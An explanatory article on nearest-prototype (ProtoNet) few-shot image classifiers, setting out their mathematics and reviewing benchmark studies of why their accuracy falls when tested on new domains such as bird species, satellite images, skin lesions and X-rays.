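# Why few-shot prototype classifiers lose accuracy in new domains

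## How nearest-prototype classification works and what it assumes

In few-shot classification, a machine-learning program must sort examples into classes after receiving only a handful of labelled examples of each class. This problem arises where labels are scarce, and Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019), in *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, mention rare skin diseases and aircraft wreckage in satellite pictures. A nearest-prototype classifier is one of the simplest methods for the task. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, the program averages the lists for each class to get a prototype, and a new image goes to the class with the nearest prototype. The method does well when the new classes resemble the network's training classes, but it often does much worse on a different kind of image, such as when a network trained on everyday photographs has to tell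 skin lesions apart.

Suppose a classifier receives one labelled photograph each of a lion, a trumpet, a bus, a mushroom and a teapot, five classes that were absent from its training data. It must then sort 75 unlabelled photographs, fifteen per class, into those classes. Random guessing would get about a fifth of them right. This is a 5-way 1-shot task, meaning that it has five classes and one labelled example of each. The labelled photographs form the support set, the unlabelled ones form the query set, and the two sets together make an episode. Accuracy varies a good deal between episodes, so papers usually report the mean over several hundred.

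The network in this procedure, called the encoder, maps each image to a vector called its embedding. The space of these vectors is the embedding space. The prototype of a class is the mean of the embeddings of its support examples. If only one teapot photograph is labelled, the teapot prototype is that photograph's embedding.

### The prototype rule and its training

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, gave the scheme its standard form, the prototypical network or ProtoNet. If z₁ to z_K are the embeddings of a class's K support examples, the prototype is

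c = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K.

A query with embedding z lies at squared Euclidean distance dⱼ = ‖z − cⱼ‖² from the prototype of class j. That is the squared difference in each coordinate, added up over all coordinates. In a 5-way task the classifier gives class j the probability

pⱼ = exp(−dⱼ) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + … + exp(−d₅)).

This formula is a softmax. It makes the five probabilities add up to one, and the most probable class is the one with the nearest prototype.

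Training fits the encoder to this rule. It uses a long run of small tasks from the source domain, meaning the classes and images available for training. One training episode goes like this:

1. Pick some source classes at random.
2. From each class, pick K images as support and some of the remaining images as queries.
3. Run all the images through the encoder, with the same weights for support and queries.
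4. Average the support embeddings of each class into a prototype.
5. For each query, compute the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Written out, it is the squared distance to the correct prototype plus log(exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₂) + …), with one term for each class in the episode.
6. Average the loss over the queries and change the encoder's weights a little in the direction that lowers it.

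Then the program throws the prototypes away and starts again with other classes. Only the encoder's weights survive from one episode to the next. (The pseudocode in the 2017 paper divides the support sum by the number of classes in the episode. That contradicts the paper's own definition of a prototype and looks like a slip; the divisor should be the number of support examples per class.)

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced training in episodes, based on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". Matching Networks label a query by a weighted vote of the individual support examples, with more weight for those at a smaller angle to it in the embedding space. Relation Networks, from *Learning to Compare* (2017), replace the fixed distance with a small trained module that scores how well a query matches a class (Chen,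 Wang and colleagues, 2019, *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*). All of these are metric-based classifiers, which means they label an example by its distance or similarity to labelled ones.

Snell and colleagues followed the matching principle only in part. They found it best to train and test with the same number of examples per class, but they trained with 20 or 30 classes per episode for tests that had five. They guessed that the harder training task forces the network to make finer distinctions in the embedding space.

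The usual benchmark in those years was miniImageNet, which Vinyals and colleagues created as a manageable subset of the large ImageNet photo collection. It has 100 classes of 600 colour images, each 84 by 84 pixels. Snell and colleagues used a later version with 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. With a small four-layer encoder, ProtoNet reached 49.42% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks and 68.20% on 5-way 5-shot tasks. The best earlier methods in their comparison reached 43.56% and 60.60%.

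Those figures have since been surpassed. Karania and Maul (2026), in *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, report 98.34% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks by applying the same plain rule to features from a modern pretrained encoder. The comparison favors the newer system because its encoder was trained on ImageNet, almost certainly including the "new" test classes. The class splits also differ. Still, miniImageNet now leaves little room to measure further progress.

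### What squared distance implies

The mean is the best single representative of a class under squared Euclidean distance. Let r be any point that might stand for the class. Then

‖z₁ − r‖² + … + ‖z_K − r‖² = ‖z₁ − c‖² + … + ‖z_K − c‖² + K‖c − r‖².

The cross terms vanish because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Only the last term on the right depends on r, and it reaches its minimum of zero when r equals c. The mean is "best" only in the sense that it is closest to the support examples, which may not be typical of their class.

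Snell and colleagues take this fact from a general theorem about Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like functions that includes squared Euclidean distance. Cosine distance, which compares only the angles of vectors, is not in the family. They conjecture that this is the main reason Euclidean distance clearly beat cosine distance in their experiments. Karania and Maul also found that Euclidean distance did better, by 0.4 percentage points on bird photographs, 4.0 on satellite images and 2.7 on images of skin lesions. But their result does not settle the conjecture, because their cosine classifier averaged the similarities to individual support examples instead of using the examples' mean.

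The prototype rule is also a linear classifier, despite the squares in it. Expanding the negative squared distance gives

−‖z − cⱼ‖² = −‖z‖² + 2cⱼ·z − ‖cⱼ‖².

The term −‖z‖² is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a linear score wⱼ·z + bⱼ, with weights wⱼ = 2cⱼ and bias bⱼ = −‖cⱼ‖². The boundary between two classes is therefore flat and crosses the line segment between their prototypes at its midpoint, at a right angle.

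For example, if two prototypes in the plane are at (1, 0) and (3, 0), a query at (1.8, 5) has squared distances of 25.64 and 26.44 to them, a difference of 0.8. The linear scores are 2.6 and 1.8, which also differ by 0.8. With two classes, this difference gives the nearer one a probability of 0.69. A query at (1.8, 0) would get the same probability, although it lies much closer to both prototypes. The classifier uses only the differences between squared distances, not their overall size, so an image unlike anything in the support set can still get a confident label.

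Since the rule draws only flat boundaries, the encoder has to supply any non-linearity the task needs. Snell and colleagues hypothesize that the rule works so well because the encoder can learn all of it. That is plausible for source classes, because training keeps adjusting the encoder until flat boundaries separate them. But the encoder is not adjusted this way for classes in a new domain.

*Mochi* (2026), a paper on models for graph data, analyses prototype classifiers that score by the inner product cⱼ·z and omit the bias term. The decision boundaries of these classifiers always pass through the origin. If every embedding shifts by the same vector, the classes remain as separable as before, but the boundary does not move with them. A large enough shift puts all the queries on one side of the boundary, and accuracy on a balanced two-class task drops to 50%.

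The Euclidean rule avoids this failure because when support and query embeddings shift together, the prototypes shift with them and every distance stays the same. Rotating all the embeddings also preserves the distances, and scaling them equally in all directions keeps the same prototype nearest. A new domain therefore lowers accuracy only by changing how the classes are positioned relative to one another and to the spread within each class, not merely by occupying a different region of the embedding space.

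The nearest-prototype rule suits classes whose embeddings follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution around the prototype cⱼ, with the same variance σ² in every direction and for every class. The density of class j at z is then proportional to exp(−‖z − cⱼ‖² / 2σ²). If all classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives class j a probability equal to this term divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. With σ² = ½, this is exactly the ProtoNet softmax. Other values of σ² make the probabilities sharper or flatter but don't change the ranking of the classes.

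Nearest-prototype classification is the best possible rule for equally common, equally spread, spherical Gaussian classes with known centres. It can still work for classes with other shapes, but another rule may do better, especially when classes spread unequally. Real embeddings depart from this model. In *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification*, Hou and Sato (2021) point out that a network whose last layer sets negative values to zero cannot produce Gaussian embeddings. They derived an upper bound on the error rate that holds without Gaussian shape or equal spread. With the separation between classes held fixed, the bound rises when embeddings vary more in length, when classes differ more in their total spread, and when the spread within classes grows relative to the distance between them.

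### How far a prototype lies from its class

The Gaussian model takes the centres as known, whereas a few-shot classifier has to estimate them. Let μ be the true mean of a class in the embedding space, over all the images that the class could supply, and let Σ be its covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and together. The trace tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances over all coordinates. With K independently drawn support examples, the error of the prototype is

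c − μ = ((z₁ − μ) + … + (z_K − μ)) / K.

Take the squared length and average over all possible support sets. The products of different examples average to zero, because the examples are independent. Each of the K squared terms contributes tr(Σ), and the division by K has become a division by K². So the expected squared error is

E‖c − μ‖² = K · tr(Σ) / K² = tr(Σ) / K.

Whatever the shape of the distribution, the expected squared distance between a prototype and the true class mean is the sum of the coordinates' variances divided by the number of examples. Using five examples instead of one therefore cuts the squared error to a fifth and the typical distance by a factor of about 2.2. Coordinates that don't help tell the classes apart still add their variance, so an embedding with hundreds of noisy, useless coordinates yields poor prototypes even when a few good coordinates would be enough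 to separate the classes.

Adding support examples does not reduce a query's own scatter around its class mean. Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, show that when all classes share the same covariance Σ, the difference between a query and a prototype built from K examples has covariance (1 + 1/K)Σ. The factor is 2 for one example, 1.2 for five and 1.1 for ten, and it never falls below 1. Under the same condition, a query's squared distance to another class's prototype exceeds its squared distance to its own by an average of ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², the squared distance between the two class means. More examples don't change this average margin, but they reduce the fluctuation around it.

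The measured accuracies are consistent with this. Cao and colleagues trained a small ProtoNet on 5-shot episodes from miniImageNet and tested it with one to ten support examples per class. Accuracy was 44.75% with one example, 56.61% with two, 67.23% with five and 72.36% with ten, and the tenth example added only half a point. Accuracy also depends on the number of examples per class used in training. A ProtoNet trained with ten scored 39.99% on 1-shot tasks, nine points below one trained with a single example. An encoder can evidently fit its training conditions too closely even when the kind of image stays the same.

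Karania and Maul tested the error formula directly on three kinds of image, using one frozen encoder (one whose weights stay fixed). They measured the distance from each prototype to the mean of fifteen labelled queries of the same class, and divided it by the average distance between the classes' query means. The mean of fifteen queries is itself an estimate with squared error tr(Σ)/15, so the predicted total squared error is tr(Σ)(1/K + 1/15). Going from one example to five should cut that total to a quarter and so halve the distance. The measured distance almost exactly halved, from 0.758 to 0.382 for photographs of birds, from 1.001 to 0.503 for satellite images and from 2.062 to 1.029 for skin lesions.

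Averaging more examples reduces the prototype's error at the same rate in all three domains, but the error starts at very different levels. With five examples per class, a typical skin-lesion prototype is still as far from the centre of its class as the classes are from each other, because this encoder scatters each lesion class widely compared with the gaps between classes.

### New classes and new domains

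Every few-shot test involves new classes, but only some involve a new domain. Guo and colleagues define a domain as a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. In cross-domain few-shot learning, the source and target inputs follow different distributions, and no class belongs to both. Here, domain shift means this difference in input distributions. Training on 64 classes of miniImageNet and testing on 20 others changes the classes but not the type of image, whereas training on miniImageNet and testing on chest X-rays changes both.

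Two related research fields deal with inputs that change while the classes stay the same. In domain adaptation, a program might learn to recognise chairs, cups and bicycles in photographs and then have to recognise them in drawings, with access to some drawings in advance. In domain generalisation, it gets no drawings in advance. *Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Visual Recognition* (Xu, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) compares these problems.

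| Problem | Do the inputs change? | Do the classes change? | Target data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot learning in one domain | No | Yes | A few labelled examples per class |
| Domain adaptation | Yes | No | Unlabelled examples, sometimes with a few labelled ones |
| Domain generalisation | Yes | No | None |
| Cross-domain few-shot learning | Yes | Yes | A few labelled examples per class |

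When the classes stay the same across domains, a method can try to move the embeddings of drawn chairs onto those of photographed chairs. If the classes are disjoint, they have no such counterparts, and the few labelled target examples are the only guide to what the target classes are. Xu and colleagues also sort target domains by why their images look different: they show finer subclasses of the source categories, have another artistic style, or were made in another way, such as X-rays instead of photographs. They consider the change of imaging method the hardest.

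Few-shot learning theory mostly assumes no domain shift. Cao and colleagues explicitly assume that every unseen class comes from the same distribution as the training classes. Guo and colleagues observe that meta-learning methods, which learn from many training tasks how to handle a new one, implicitly assume a single distribution of tasks. Vinyals and colleagues warned from the start that their model would stop working as test tasks moved far from the training tasks. In one experiment, they removed 118 classes from ImageNet, once at random and once by taking out all the dogs. As a baseline, they used embeddings from a conventional image classifier trained on the remaining classes, which gave 87.6% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks with the random classes and 59.8% with the dogs. Dog breeds look alike, so part of that gap would probably remain for an encoder trained on other dogs.

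Researchers disagree about how strictly to read the assumption. Chen and colleagues describe new classes from the same dataset as a setting without domain shift. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that even miniImageNet breaks the assumption, because tasks, meaning whole sets of classes, must come from one distribution. Thousands of 5-way tasks drawn from all 100 classes would use nearly every class, so the classes in the training and test tasks would overlap heavily, whereas in miniImageNet they do not overlap at all.

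This affects how methods rank. Setlur and colleagues found that ProtoNet ranked first or tied for first on two benchmarks whose training and test tasks came from the same distribution. On miniImageNet, where the test classes are absent from training, it ranked third of four methods, 1.5 points behind the best. Handling new classes therefore already requires a mild form of out-of-distribution generalisation, which means performing well on data from a distribution other than the training one. A change in the kind of image adds a further shift.

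### What crosses into the target domain

When a ProtoNet moves to a new domain, it keeps the same encoder and still measures squared Euclidean distance in the encoder's output space. It computes new prototypes from the target support set, so prototypes of source classes such as lions do not interfere with recognising skin lesions.

An experiment in *Visual Distribution Anchoring for Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2026) suggests that it is worth recomputing prototypes from images in the target domain. A mapping trained on ImageNet predicted each class's prototype from its name alone. On held-out ImageNet classes, the predictions were very close to the true class means, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction), but they transferred poorly to other datasets. Prototypes computed from sixteen real target images per class reached 66.16% accuracy on those datasets, against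 49.91% for the paper's baseline.

If a ProtoNet fails in a new domain even with plenty of support examples, the fault must therefore lie in the encoder or in the distance. Training does not rule this out, because the loss depends only on distances between the embeddings of source images. Two encoders that agree on every source image have the same training loss, even if one clearly separates satellite images of forests from those of rivers and the other maps both to the same place. The loss does not determine the position, spread or separation of target classes, and in this sense the embedding space lacks an explicit class geometry.

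Target embeddings have some structure because the same weights process source and target images, and the edges, colours and textures that distinguish source classes may distinguish target classes too. But this structure is a by-product of training on the source classes.

The training loss does shape the geometry of the source classes. Hou and Sato trained two networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using two-dimensional embeddings so that they could plot the results. The ProtoNet loss clustered each class's embeddings around their mean. The ordinary classification loss, which only has to make the classes linearly separable, produced classes that stretched away from the origin. Prototypes taken directly from conventionally trained encoders also classified less accurately than a ProtoNet. Rescaling all embeddings to the same length and reducing the spread within classes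 relative to the distance between them raised accuracy to the ProtoNet's level. The prototype rule evidently benefits from compact classes, which ProtoNet training produces only for the classes it trains on.

A class that resembles a source class may not have a similar spread either. *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency* (2025) compared the shapes of classes' distributions in the embeddings of ResNet-34, a conventionally trained, mid-sized image network. Within one dataset, classes with similar means tended to have distributions of similar shape. This pattern did not hold between CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, and ImageNet, although both consist of photographs of ordinary things.

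## From everyday objects to bird species: the 2019 comparison

By 2019 there were many few-shot methods, but their published accuracies were hard to compare because papers used different encoders, image augmentation and training details. Chen and colleagues re-implemented several methods in one codebase. They also added a test that most few-shot papers had left out, training the encoder on the everyday objects in miniImageNet and testing each method on bird species.

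The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Chen and colleagues split the species at random into 100 for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing. The cross-domain test used only the validation and test species. Each test task had five species, with five labelled photographs and 16 queries per species, and the reported accuracies are means over 600 tasks. Every method used ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained from scratch with the same optimiser and the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

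### The six methods

Two of the six methods do without episodes. The simpler one, called Baseline, is ordinary transfer learning:

1. Put a linear layer on top of the encoder and train both to tell all the source classes apart at once.
2. Throw away the linear layer and freeze the encoder.
3. For each test task, train a new linear layer on the support set, in 100 steps of four images each.

Baseline++ follows the same steps with a different layer. It scores class j by the cosine of the angle between the embedding z and a weight vector wⱼ,

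sⱼ = wⱼ·z / (‖wⱼ‖ ‖z‖),

multiplied by a learned scale. Training therefore draws the embeddings of a class towards a common direction and reduces the spread within classes. The weight vectors work much like prototypes, except that the program learns them by gradient descent instead of averaging.

The other four methods, ProtoNet, Matching Networks (MatchingNet), Relation Networks (RelationNet) and model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), train on episodes. MAML trains starting weights so that a few more training steps on a support set produce a good classifier. For the 5-shot tests, each of the four methods trained on 40,000 episodes, and Chen and colleagues kept the version of each that did best on the validation classes. In the cross-domain test those classes were birds, so these methods had a little indirect help from the target domain.

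At test time, Baseline and ProtoNet both freeze the encoder and separate classes with flat boundaries. ProtoNet derives these boundaries from the class means, while Baseline fits them directly to the 25 support images. Baseline can therefore, for example, give little weight to a coordinate that varies a lot within every species.

### What each method lost

The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy in percent, with the cross-domain loss in percentage points. The within-dataset figures come from the same ResNet-18 experiments.

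| Method | miniImageNet to CUB | Within CUB | Within miniImageNet | Loss against CUB | Loss against miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.57 | 82.85 | 74.27 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Baseline++ | 62.04 | 83.58 | 75.68 | 21.5 | 13.6 |
| ProtoNet | 62.02 | 86.64 | 73.68 | 24.6 | 11.7 |
| RelationNet | 57.71 | 84.05 | 69.83 | 26.3 | 12.1 |
| MatchingNet | 53.07 | 84.45 | 68.88 | 31.4 | 15.8 |
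| MAML | 51.34 | 83.47 | 65.72 | 32.1 | 14.4 |

The comparison with CUB is the more informative one, because it keeps the test species and changes the training images. ProtoNet was the best of the six methods when it trained on other birds. When it trained on everyday objects, its error rate on the test birds rose from 13% to 38%. A shortage of training data cannot explain this, since miniImageNet has 60,000 images and the 100 training species of CUB have only about 5,900. (Large pretrained encoders have since raised accuracy on CUB far above all these figures.)

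All six methods scored higher within CUB than within miniImageNet, so bird species are not especially hard to tell apart for an encoder that has trained on other species, even though they look more alike than buses and teapots do. Training on everyday objects does much less to make an encoder represent details such as the shape of a beak or a bar on a wing. Both datasets consist of ordinary photographs, so the finer distinctions between species probably account for much of the loss in accuracy, although the experiment doesn't separate them from other differences between the datasets.

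Among the metric-based methods, ProtoNet's accuracy in the new domain was 4.3 points higher than RelationNet's and 9.0 points higher than MatchingNet's. ProtoNet lost about as much accuracy as RelationNet on both measures, and only MatchingNet clearly lost more. ProtoNet therefore already had most of its lead over RelationNet in the old domains.

With one labelled example per species, the three methods are almost equally accurate. *Adaptation-Agnostic Meta-Training* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same codebase and reports 42.71% for ProtoNet, 41.10% for MatchingNet and 40.74% for RelationNet. Going from one example to five adds 19 points for ProtoNet but only 12 for MatchingNet, which does not average its support examples. Averaging seems especially useful when a class's embeddings are widely scattered, as expected from the formula for the prototype's error.

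### Lack of adaptation as an explanation

Chen and colleagues (2019) conclude that the episodic methods fail to adapt. These methods train on thousands of support sets, all from one dataset, and this training does not prepare them for classes that differ too much from those in that dataset. Baseline instead trains a new classifier on whatever examples it gets.

"A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification" links the change in ranking to the distance between training and test classes. That distance is smallest within CUB, where all the classes are birds, and ProtoNet beat Baseline there by 3.8 points. The distance is larger within miniImageNet, judging by how far apart the classes lie in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, and there ProtoNet trailed Baseline by 0.6 points. It is largest in the cross-domain test, where ProtoNet trailed by 3.6 points.

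To test the explanation, they gave the episodic methods more opportunity to adapt:

- For MatchingNet and ProtoNet, they froze the encoder and trained a new softmax classifier on the support set, as in Baseline.
- For MAML, they raised the number of training steps on the support set to 100.
- For RelationNet, they split the five examples of each class into three support and two query images and trained the comparison module further on these.

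MatchingNet and MAML improved markedly, with the largest gains on the birds. RelationNet improved less, and ProtoNet's accuracy could fall when the source and target classes were similar.

This is good evidence that MatchingNet and MAML had adapted too little, but much weaker evidence about ProtoNet. Chen and colleagues suspect that a new classifier at test time no longer matches the way ProtoNet's encoder was trained, and they recommend that methods learn how to adapt during training. But Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, found that the training method and the adaptation method can be "completely disentangled", meaning that researchers can study and choose each separately. That makes a mismatch a less likely cause. Perhaps the class means were already close to the best classifier for nearby classes, so fitting a more flexible one to 25 images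 would mainly add noise.

Baseline++ is also hard to reconcile with the explanation. It trains a new classifier on the support set, as Baseline does, but it was only about as accurate as ProtoNet, which trains nothing at test time. Chen and colleagues suggest that reducing the spread within the source classes may have made the encoder less adaptable. If so, part of the problem arises during training, before the program has seen any target example.

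*Adaptation-Agnostic Meta-Training* includes a method close to what the 2019 team recommended. It fits a small new neural network to the support embeddings of every task, in both training and testing, so the encoder learns alongside the adaptation. On the 5-shot bird tasks it reached 57.78%, four points below ProtoNet. A combination of this network, class means and a MAML-style classifier reached 64.63%. Training the encoder with adaptation was evidently not enough by itself, and class means were still useful.

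### Adapting the classifier or the encoder

So far, "adaptation" has mostly meant a new classifier on a frozen encoder. Nakamura and Harada (2019), in *Revisiting Fine-tuning for Few-shot Learning*, used the same pair of datasets to test which parts of the network need to change. They trained one ResNet-18 with a cosine classifier and another with a linear classifier, both without episodes. For each bird task, they initialized the cosine classifier with the class means of embeddings rescaled to length one, so it began as a kind of prototype classifier. The linear classifier started from a linear support vector machine fitted to the support set. They then continued training different parts of each network on the support images.

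| Parts trained further on the support set | Cosine classifier, accuracy (%) | Linear classifier, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.11 | 64.96 |
| Classifier only | 60.26 | 65.51 |
| Classifier and batch normalisation | 68.19 | 65.59 |
| Whole network | 71.83 | 68.67 |

(Batch normalisation layers rescale and shift each channel inside the network.)

The first row nearly matches the results of the 2019 comparison. Class means on a conventionally trained encoder scored 62.11%, against 62.02% for ProtoNet, and the fitted linear classifier again scored about three points higher. Training only the classifier further barely changed the linear version's accuracy and lowered the cosine version's by 1.9 points. Training the whole network raised the cosine version's accuracy by 9.7 points.

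Most of the available improvement therefore came from changing the embeddings rather than drawing better boundaries between them. The same treatment also helped within miniImageNet, but only by 5.1 points, which narrowed the difference between the two settings from 10.8 points to 6.2. Using larger encoders instead, without further training, did not help. Class means from networks of 34 to 152 layers scored between 53.78% and 61.54% on the birds, all below the 18-layer network.

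These results are compatible with a modified version of Chen and colleagues' explanation. ProtoNet does lack adaptation on the bird tasks, but its encoder is the part that most needs adapting. Why the encoder's features suit the new classes badly is a separate question. In *Revisiting Prototypical Network for Cross Domain Few Shot Learning*, Zhou (2023) starts from the same drop in accuracy between miniImageNet and CUB and looks for a cause within ProtoNet itself.

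### Training settings and noise

ProtoNet's 3.6-point deficit to Baseline may partly reflect how it was trained. Chen and colleagues trained every episodic method on 5-way episodes to keep the comparison uniform, although ProtoNet was designed to train with more classes. In their test on miniImageNet with a four-layer encoder, ProtoNet scored 64.24% on 5-shot tasks after 5-way training and 66.68% after 20-way training. They expected a deeper encoder to remove this disadvantage, and ProtoNet did improve quickly with depth, but they did not repeat the 20-way comparison on the bird tasks. If the same 2.4-point gain applied there, ProtoNet would come within about a point of Baseline.

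Training in episodes may limit ProtoNet's accuracy. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, found that its accuracy depends heavily on how many classes and images go into each episode. A related loss that compares all the images in a batch did better in every configuration they tried. An episode uses only the distances between queries and support examples. With 20 classes, five support images and 15 queries per class, dropping this restriction yields over 150% more pairs to learn from. Each experiment trained and tested on a single dataset, so the results do not show how much of the gain would remain on birds.

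Training also adds noise. The 95% confidence intervals in the 2019 comparison, about ±0.7 points, reflect only which test tasks were sampled. In the notes to their published code, *CloserLookFewShot implementation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other users' results differed from theirs by about 4 to 5 points on CUB and 1 to 2 on miniImageNet. A gap of 3.6 points between two methods is within that range, but ProtoNet's loss of 24.6 points and MatchingNet's deficit of 12.5 points to Baseline are far outside it.

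### A second pair: handwritten characters

In an appendix to the 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues repeat the cross-domain test with handwriting. The source is Omniglot, which contains characters from 50 alphabets. They removed the Latin letters, leaving 1,597 classes. The target is EMNIST, which has 62 classes of digits and upper- and lower-case English letters, 31 of them for testing. They used a four-layer encoder and no image augmentation.

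| Method | 1-shot accuracy (%) | 5-shot accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.94 | 86.00 |
| Baseline++ | 64.74 | 87.31 |
| ProtoNet | 70.43 | 87.04 |
| RelationNet | 75.55 | 88.94 |
| MatchingNet | 72.71 | 87.60 |
| MAML | 72.04 | 88.24 |

Baseline had the lowest accuracy here. With five examples it was only three points behind the best method, but with one example all four episodic methods beat it by at least six points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of augmentation, which they say let Baseline and Baseline++ fit the source classes too closely. They may be right, but the result still shows that a newly trained classifier is not always more accurate in a new domain.

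The number of examples per class also affects which classifier is more accurate. On miniImageNet, Chen and colleagues used the same four-layer Baseline encoder to compare a newly trained linear layer with a classifier that copied the label of the nearest support example by cosine distance. With one example per class, which gives a trained classifier little to learn from, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 44.18% and the linear layer 42.11%. With five, the linear layer scored 62.53% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 56.68%.

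ProtoNet scored 99.15% on 5-shot tasks within Omniglot, so its accuracy fell by about 12 points when it was tested on EMNIST. Part of that drop may not come from the domain shift, because some EMNIST classes, such as the digit 0 and the capital O, are hard to tell apart when handwritten. There is no accuracy figure for training and testing within EMNIST to check this against.

Both experiments also involve fairly small domain shifts, from photographs to other photographs and from handwriting to other handwriting. Guo and colleagues criticised earlier cross-domain studies for using only natural images and built a benchmark that includes larger shifts.

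## From everyday photographs to crops, satellites, skin and X-rays

Guo and colleagues kept miniImageNet as the source for their benchmark, BSCD-FSL, and chose four target datasets that look less and less like it. They ordered the datasets by three criteria: whether the images have perspective (nearer things look larger), whether they show natural scenes, and whether they are in colour. The sizes in this table come from *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same benchmark.

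| Dataset | Contents | Perspective | Natural scenes | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 54,306 photographs of leaves from 14 crops, healthy or diseased | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EuroSAT | 27,000 satellite images of ten kinds of land use | No | Yes | Yes |
| ISIC2018 | 10,015 close-up images of seven kinds of skin lesion | No | No | Yes |
| ChestX | X-rays of lung diseases, from a collection of 108,948 | No | No | No |

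Every encoder was a ResNet-10, a smaller version of the ResNet-18 used in the bird tests. Each test task had five classes, with 5, 20 or 50 labelled images and 15 query images per class. Every method was tested on the same 600 tasks.

### Comparison with an untrained encoder

The benchmark includes a baseline for measuring how much training on miniImageNet helps. Guo and colleagues froze a ResNet-10 with random weights and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of the support set. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four datasets.

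| Method | 5 shots | 20 shots | 50 shots | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchingNet | 47.5 | 55.7 | 47.4 | 50.21 |
| Untrained encoder, linear classifier | 46.8 | 56.3 | 58.8 | 53.99 |
| RelationNet | 48.2 | 55.8 | 59.4 | 54.48 |
| MetaOptNet | 47.9 | 59.3 | 64.9 | 57.35 |
| ProtoNet | 54.2 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 59.78 |
| Frozen pretrained encoder, linear classifier | 58.0 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 64.24 |
| Fine-tuning of all layers, linear classifier | 60.6 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 67.23 |

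(MetaOptNet trains its encoder in episodes, like ProtoNet, but fits a linear classifier to each support set. The last two rows use an encoder trained conventionally on the miniImageNet classes.)

ProtoNet was the best of the episodic methods, beating MetaOptNet, a newer method that had led on the standard tests. Feature-wise transformation, a training technique meant for unseen domains, lowered average accuracy for all three methods with a full comparison.

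MatchingNet has a lower average than the untrained encoder, but the two are level at 5 and 20 shots. MatchingNet falls behind only at 50 shots, where its accuracy is 23 points lower on EuroSAT and 18 points lower on CropDiseases than at 20 shots. Guo and colleagues' explanation for the lower average is that episodic methods may fit the source tasks so closely that they generalise badly to others. But extra labelled images should not make good features worse, so the drop looks more like a problem with how MatchingNet handles a support set of 250 images than evidence that its encoder is worse than a random one.

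The paper's main result is that episodic methods trail simple fine-tuning by 12.8 points on average, but the paper does not specify which methods that average includes. A plain average of MatchingNet, RelationNet, MetaOptNet and ProtoNet is 11.8 points below fine-tuning all layers. ProtoNet alone trails by about 7.5 points (6.4 at both 5 and 20 shots, and 9.5 at 50).

Guo and colleagues report an average of 38.75% for MAML, but MAML ran out of memory at 50 shots, and you get that figure if you count the four missing results as zeros. Over the eight settings it completed, MAML averaged 58.1%, the same as ProtoNet over those eight. On the bird tasks, MAML had been 10.7 points behind ProtoNet.

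A frozen, conventionally trained encoder with a linear classifier recovers 4.5 points of ProtoNet's 7.5-point deficit, and fine-tuning recovers the other three. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 67.41% accuracy, slightly more than fine-tuning every layer. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned every layer, the first changed most relative to its original weights, which they interpreted as a sign that low-level features need to adapt. They may, but fine-tuning the last layer alone produced the average gain without this adaptation.

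### What training added in each domain

The averages hide large differences between the datasets. These are the 5-shot accuracies in percent, where guessing would give 20%.

| Dataset | Untrained encoder, linear classifier | ProtoNet | Frozen pretrained encoder, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 69.68 | 79.72 | 87.48 |
| EuroSAT | 58.00 | 73.29 | 75.69 |
| ISIC2018 | 37.91 | 39.57 | 43.56 |
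| ChestX | 21.80 | 24.05 | 25.35 |

ProtoNet, trained on everyday objects, beat the untrained encoder by 15 points on satellite images and 10 on leaves, but by only about two on skin lesions and X-rays. The 1.7-point lead on skin lesions is barely larger than the sampling error. Part of ProtoNet's small lead could come from its classifier, since the untrained encoder used a linear one. The first and last columns avoid this problem because they use the same classifier. In that comparison, the pretrained encoder beats the untrained one by 18 points on leaves and satellite images, 5.7 on skin lesions and 3.6 on X-rays. Source training produced some features that help with medical images, but far fewer than help with leaves and satellite images.

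Another experiment suggests that pretraining on a wider range of images supplies some of the missing features. Guo and colleagues combined layers from several pretrained encoders, choosing the layers that worked best on each support set. When they went from two encoders to five, adding ones trained on textures, birds and a second set of everyday objects, 50-shot accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.8% on skin lesions and from 34.4% to 37.9% on X-rays. Accuracy on leaves and satellite images changed little.

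The untrained encoder's 69.68% accuracy on CropDiseases is surprisingly high. Even with random weights, an encoder produces different embeddings for images that differ in colour or coarse texture, and the leaf photographs may differ in ways that have little to do with disease.

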